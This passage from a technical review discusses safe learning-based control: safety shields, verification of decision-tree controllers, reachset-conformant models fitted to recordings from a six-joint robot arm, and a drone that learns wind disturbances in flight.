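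A shield must also select a safe action to substitute. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses the learned model to simulate how the agent and the shield would behave over the next few steps, then chooses the safe action with the best predicted outcome. In grid worlds, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path, including after the environment changed. The learned model affects only the reward, because Jin and colleagues assume a correct safety controller is available.

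### Rare failures behind high scores

Training rewards a controller for its average performance, which can hide rare violations. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examines this with *decision-tree* controllers, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one state variable. It shows how much a count of violations can miss, though it does not test safety during learning, because it needs the true equations and learns no model.

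The verifier starts with a box of initial states and calculates which boxes the system can reach at each step, splitting them where the tree's output changes. If a box leaves the safe region, VESPA traces it back to earlier states. It then retrains the controller, starting half of the episodes from those states, and verifies it again.

König and colleagues first checked six CartPole controllers with almost the highest possible score. VESPA could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and for one it could prove safety for only 27. An unsafe verdict can be a false alarm because VESPA's boxes are slightly too large, but the researchers found episodes that actually failed for two of the six. One of the two failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01 per cent chance of revealing this. By the formula for clean runs, ruling out a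 failure rate that high with 95 per cent confidence would take about 25 million episodes without a failure.

In 48 CartPole runs, retraining raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 when König and colleagues retrained from ordinary starting states. No run was proved safe for 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory, and the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. In a second task, which required reaching a goal rather than staying safe, a car had to climb out of a valley within 200 steps. VESPA produced a controller proved to do this in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 when ordinary starting states were used.

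### What simulated benchmarks can show

A simulator lets researchers run competing methods from the same starting states, repeat each run and count violations that would destroy a real machine. These tests can show that a method fails, or what a component contributes if only that component changes, as with ActSafe's error margin. Violation counts are harder to compare between papers. For example, Luo and Ma end an episode at the first violation and count unsafe episodes, while Wang and Zhu count unsafe steps.

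These simulators are also unusually easy to learn because their equations are short and consist largely of products, sines and cosines, which VELM's regression can use. A tyre that suddenly starts to slide, or a motor with worn gears, may have no such short formula. The small number of state variables makes learning easier too, so success on a pendulum is weak evidence that the method would work on a robot with dozens of joints.

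Most of these experiments do not make full use of the simulator's known equations. Wang and Zhu verified their linear controllers only under the learned equations. A second check under the true equations, like the one VESPA performs, could show whether the error interval was large enough, including at states that no training run visited.

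## Trials on physical robots

Unlike a simulated pendulum, a physical robot arm has no exactly known equations. Its joints flex, its friction changes with load and temperature, and its commands arrive a few milliseconds late. Trials on the real arm can test whether the model covers all these effects, which a proof about the arm has to assume. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (2018) points out that the argument for the model has to come from tests of the real system.

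### Reachset conformance

A *test case* consists of an initial state, the inputs applied from then on, and the outputs y measured at each step up to some limit. For the same initial state and inputs, the model gives a reachable set R_k at each step k. The model is *reachset conformant* to the recordings if

y_k ∈ R_k for every test case and every step k.

Conformance is checked separately at each time step. Suppose a model's output is constant during each run and can be any value between 0 and 1. A recording of 0 followed by 1 conforms to this model, although no single run produces it. Safety proofs still carry over to the system because they depend only on which states it can be in at each time, but other properties, such as the output staying constant, do not.

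In the scalar set-membership example, the model x⁺ = 1.25x + u missed the first recorded next state by 0.025 and matched the second exactly. Adding a disturbance of up to 0.025 therefore makes the model conformant. The set-membership analysis, by contrast, assumed noise of up to 0.1 and allowed model errors of up to 0.2. Conformance does not require a noise bound in advance, but the smallest disturbance that fits the existing recordings may be much too small for later recordings.

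The noise bound is hard to guess on real machines. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) cites earlier work on robot arms in which set-membership identification often left no consistent model, so the researchers had to raise the assumed noise by hand.

### Fitting the model and the controller together

Liu and colleagues fit a conformant model and design its controller in one optimisation. They revised the work in 2023, and Liu reprinted the revised article in the doctoral thesis *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024).

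The arm's software first computes torques meant to cancel the effects of weight, inertia and friction. If this worked perfectly, each joint would obey q̈ = u, where q is the joint's angle, u is the commanded acceleration and each dot denotes a rate of change. Because it does not, the model of each joint includes three disturbances: a velocity error of up to α₁, an acceleration error of up to α₂ and a sensor error of up to α₃. The controller is

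u = q̈_d + ω²(q_d − q̂) + 2ζω(q̇_d − v̂),

where q_d is the desired angle, and q̂ and v̂ are estimates of the angle and velocity. An *observer*, a program that works out the velocity from the measured angles, supplies these estimates. A larger ω makes the controller react faster, and ζ sets the damping.

The optimisation chooses ω, ζ and the three disturbance sizes to minimise the size of an invariant set that contains every possible tracking error. The constraints are that the model must be conformant to all the recordings and the commanded accelerations must stay within what the motors can deliver.

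The first constraint takes little computation to check because the model is linear. Each recording's deviation is the recording minus the undisturbed model's prediction. The same set must contain the deviations from every test case, so only the largest deviation in each direction at each step matters. This reduces 497,880 test cases to 252 linear inequalities for each joint. The search over ω and ζ is nonlinear and may miss the best solution, but any solution it accepts meets both constraints.

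Fitting the model first gives a worse controller because different disturbances can explain the same recordings. Over half a second, for example, a velocity error of 0.75 rad/s moves a joint as far as an acceleration error of 3 rad/s². For joint 1, minimising the total size of the disturbances first gave a velocity error of 0.75 and no acceleration error, and the best controller for that model was slow (ω = 5.9). Optimising the model and controller together gave a velocity error of 0.035 and an acceleration error of 3.59. This total is larger, but the resulting controller was faster (ω = 24.4) and had a much smaller set of tracking errors.

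The model's error also depends on the controller, because strong feedback can make flexible parts vibrate. The researchers therefore run the arm with each new controller, record new data and optimise again. In the last round of the 2023 procedure, they keep the controller fixed and refit only the disturbances.

### Results on a six-joint arm

Both versions of the work use a six-joint Schunk LWA-4P arm. The recordings cover 33 minutes of motion between random targets. Each 4-millisecond sample starts a new test case, which lasts half a second in the 2023 version.

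In 2021, Liu and colleagues compared six candidate models of a robot arm. Some included the delay in the arm's communication, some included the observer, and one included both. With suitable disturbances, all six conformed to the initial recordings. But the models without delay led to controllers with such high gains that the real arm became unstable.

For joint 1, the simplest model gave ω = 100 and ζ = 0.9. By a standard stability calculation, an ideal joint with these gains tolerates a total delay of about 7 milliseconds, but Liu and colleagues assumed a delay of one 4-millisecond step in each direction, or 8 milliseconds in total. The model with both delay and observer gave ω = 19, which tolerates about 34 milliseconds. The initial recordings came from a hand-tuned controller with ω = 20, for which the delay hardly mattered, so small disturbances were enough to cover its effects, as in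 the wet-road problem.

The arm ran a validation motion under the new controller, and all the new measurements lay in the sets predicted by the model with both delay and observer. With the model that included only the delay, measurements from joints 5 and 6 fell outside the predicted sets. After refitting, the acceleration disturbances for these joints were 29 and 40 per cent larger.

The 2023 version includes the delay from the start and needed two rounds. The table shows results for two joints under three controllers. The error bound adds the largest possible angle error, in radians, to the largest possible velocity error, in radians per second.

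| Controller | Acceleration disturbance, joint 1 (rad/s²) | Acceleration disturbance, joint 6 (rad/s²) | Error bound, joint 1 | Error bound, joint 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised feedback, fixed observer | 3.6 | 23.3 | 0.62 | 2.39 |
| Fixed feedback, optimised observer | 1.0 | 9.4 | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| Fixed feedback, optimised observer that also estimates the disturbance | 3.6 | 55.7 | 0.54 | 4.58 |

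The disturbance needed for joint 6 varies sixfold, although the arm is the same. The variation comes partly from the optimiser's choice between velocity and acceleration errors, and partly from how each controller excites or suppresses the model's errors. Joint 6 is worse than joint 1 throughout, mainly because the software cancels joint 6's dynamics less accurately. Liu reports that the third controller reduced the angle error on the real arm, even though its combined bound was higher than the second controller's on all six joints.

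All the measured tracking errors and commands lay inside the computed sets. But the researchers had fitted the final disturbances to the last recordings, and they describe no further test on new motions. The 2021 validation run is therefore stronger evidence that a conformant model can predict what the arm will do.

Engineers can also use a conformant model to reject a controller before running it. For joint 1, the 2023 article examines three controllers designed with linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, a standard method in which the engineer chooses the relative weights of errors and inputs. One could have commanded an acceleration of 75 rad/s², above the limit of 26 rad/s². The better of the other two had an error bound of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for the combined design.

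### Nonlinear models, pedestrians and contact

The arm's software makes each joint nearly linear, but most machines can't be described so simply. In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff extend the fitting method to nonlinear models. For each test case, they approximate the model by a linear one along the expected trajectory, so a linear program can still find the disturbances. They require the approximation's reachable set to contain the recordings. The set used for verification adds a margin for the approximation's error, so it contains them too.

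Lützow and Althoff also treat input-output models, which predict the next output from the last few outputs and inputs. An engineer can start such a model directly from measurements, without estimating a hidden initial state. If some parameters are unknown, a nonlinear search chooses them and the linear program then fits the disturbances. A poor choice of parameters makes the disturbances larger, but the model is still conformant to the recordings. The later safety proof must compute reachable sets with the same algorithm or a more cautious one, because otherwise its sets might be smaller than those fitted to the recordings. They apply the method to recordings from a real vehicle but do not design a controller.

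Liu's thesis also applies conformance to people. To keep a mobile robot from hitting pedestrians, it models a person as able to accelerate in any direction up to a limit a. After t seconds, the person must be within ½at² of where they would be at constant velocity. With a limit of 2 m/s², this distance is 25 centimetres after half a second. The robot carries out a planned motion only if its reachable set does not overlap the person's while the robot is moving. Liu and colleagues checked the pedestrian model against positions from video recordings.

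For robots that must work so close to people that they might touch them, Liu and Althoff verify during operation that the force of an accidental collision with a person's hand cannot exceed a limit. The model must then describe the interaction between robot and person. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work with people, has simple formulas for converting force limits into speed limits. Liu cites studies that found these formulas too inaccurate and potentially dangerous. The robot standards Liu reviewed relied on testing, code review and documentation, and did not yet consider formal proofs.

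### Learning the wind in flight

A drone may meet a new wind on every flight, so *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) learns the disturbance during the flight. Its model adds a small neural network to a simple model in which the controller sets the drone's acceleration. A laptop retrains the network about twice a second on recent data. Ten times a second, the laptop uses conformal prediction to estimate how wrong the network may be, with more weight on recent errors. A hundred times a second, it picks the command closest to the desired one, among those that satisfy a barrier condition for every disturbance within the estimated error.

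The drone weighed 38 grams and flew figure eights for 150 seconds while three fans produced a wind of 7.6 metres per second. A motion-capture system measured its position. The drone had to stay at least 1 metre horizontally from the centres of two obstacles. The planned path came within about 0.8 metres of each centre, so the drone could keep that distance only if the safety condition changed its commands.

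One baseline, a robust controller, guards against the worst disturbance consistent with an online estimate of the disturbance's size, and does not learn a detailed model. The others, adaptive controllers, fit three numbers in a disturbance formula that the designer chooses in advance. The table gives averages over five flights. The closest approach is converted from the average minimum value of the barrier function, which is negative when the drone is inside the 1-metre limit.

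| Controller | Time inside the limit | Closest approach to the limit | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.06% | 1 cm | 27 cm |
| Adaptive, disturbance depends on position | 53.14% | −6 cm | 6 cm |
| Adaptive, constant disturbance | 53.01% | −7 cm | 6 cm |
| Learned in flight, first training after 4 s of data | 1.43% | −12 cm | 18 cm |
| Learned in flight, first training after 20 s of data | 0.38% | −0.5 cm | 16 cm |
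| Trained on one earlier flight | 0.41% | −1.5 cm | 14 cm |
| Trained on two earlier flights | 1.38% | −2.5 cm | 12 cm |

Learning let the drone fly closer to its intended path than it did under the robust controller, and spend far less time inside the limit than it did under the adaptive controllers. None of the controllers met the global safety specification in the wind. Pan and colleagues' figures show violations even by the versions trained in advance, which they write preserved safety throughout. The version that started learning earliest also went deeper inside the limit than either adaptive controller, though only briefly. With five flights per controller, some of the differences among the learned versions may be due to chance.

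The theorem in the paper does not cover these flights. It bounds the error of the learned disturbance by

½(L_t l_t + L_h l_h) + (L_h + 2)q,

where q bounds the error in the predicted state, L_t and L_h limit how fast the true and learned disturbances change with the state, and l_t and l_h limit how fast the real and predicted states change. In a simulation with a varying disturbance, this bound kept the robot 2.62 metres from the obstacle on average, compared with 1.59 metres for the robust controller. A version with an approximate bound, which compares the network with disturbances calculated from successive measurements, stayed 0.36 metres away without a violation. Pan and colleagues used the approximate bound on the real drone.

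They set the bound to hold with 90 per cent probability. At 100 commands per second, the disturbance could still exceed the bound ten times a second on average. They also smoothed the calculated disturbances to reduce noise, which may have hidden short gusts.

Other researchers have learned such corrections from the motion of real robots. Pan and colleagues cite Neural-Fly (2022) and SHIELD (2025). Neural-Fly adapts to strong wind in flight but first needs about 12 minutes of training flights. SHIELD learns how a humanoid robot's motion differs from its model and uses that difference in a barrier condition for navigation.

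### Whether past measurements say enough about future ones

The main objection to conformance is that past recordings cannot prove that future measurements will fit the model. Liu accepts this but argues that enough testing can increase confidence.

The 497,880 test cases from 33 minutes of motion overlap, and amount to only about 4,000 separate half-second stretches. Suppose these stretches were independent and future motions came from the same distribution. With three fitted disturbance sizes, the formula from the scenario approach then gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.16 per cent of future stretches will leave the predicted sets. That could still be 11 stretches in every hour of operation. Most would probably be harmless, but Liu cites an argument that robots near people need a failure probability below 10⁻⁸. Showing this with clean runs alone would take about 300 million runs.

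One reply is to run more and better tests. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* distinguishes conformance checking, which uses existing observations, from conformance testing, which must produce enough observations to support the model and may select the test cases automatically. Liu used random motions and suggests that these may already be enough. But more random motions under the original controller would have been very unlikely to reveal the delay problem, which became serious only at much higher gains. Finding it required running the new controller, and Liu and colleagues warn that deliberately testing unstable behaviour can endanger the robot and its operator.

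Engineers can also enlarge the disturbances by a safety factor. In the 2023 design for joint 1, the computed commands reached 23.6 rad/s², against a limit of 26, so the disturbances could grow by about a tenth before the controller needed changing. That margin would have been too small for joints 5 and 6 in 2021, when their acceleration disturbances grew by 29 and 40 per cent after one round of new data.

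A third reply is to keep checking conformance while the machine runs. Liu proposes a monitor that brings the arm to a safe stop as soon as a measurement leaves the predicted set. The engineer then adds the new test case and refits the disturbances. If the commands no longer fit within the motors' limits, the engineer must also redesign the controller. As on the wet road, the monitor helps only if a safe response is still available. An arm that can lock its joints and rest in any position plausibly has one, but finding one is much harder for a drone in a strong wind, which has to keep flying under control until it can land.
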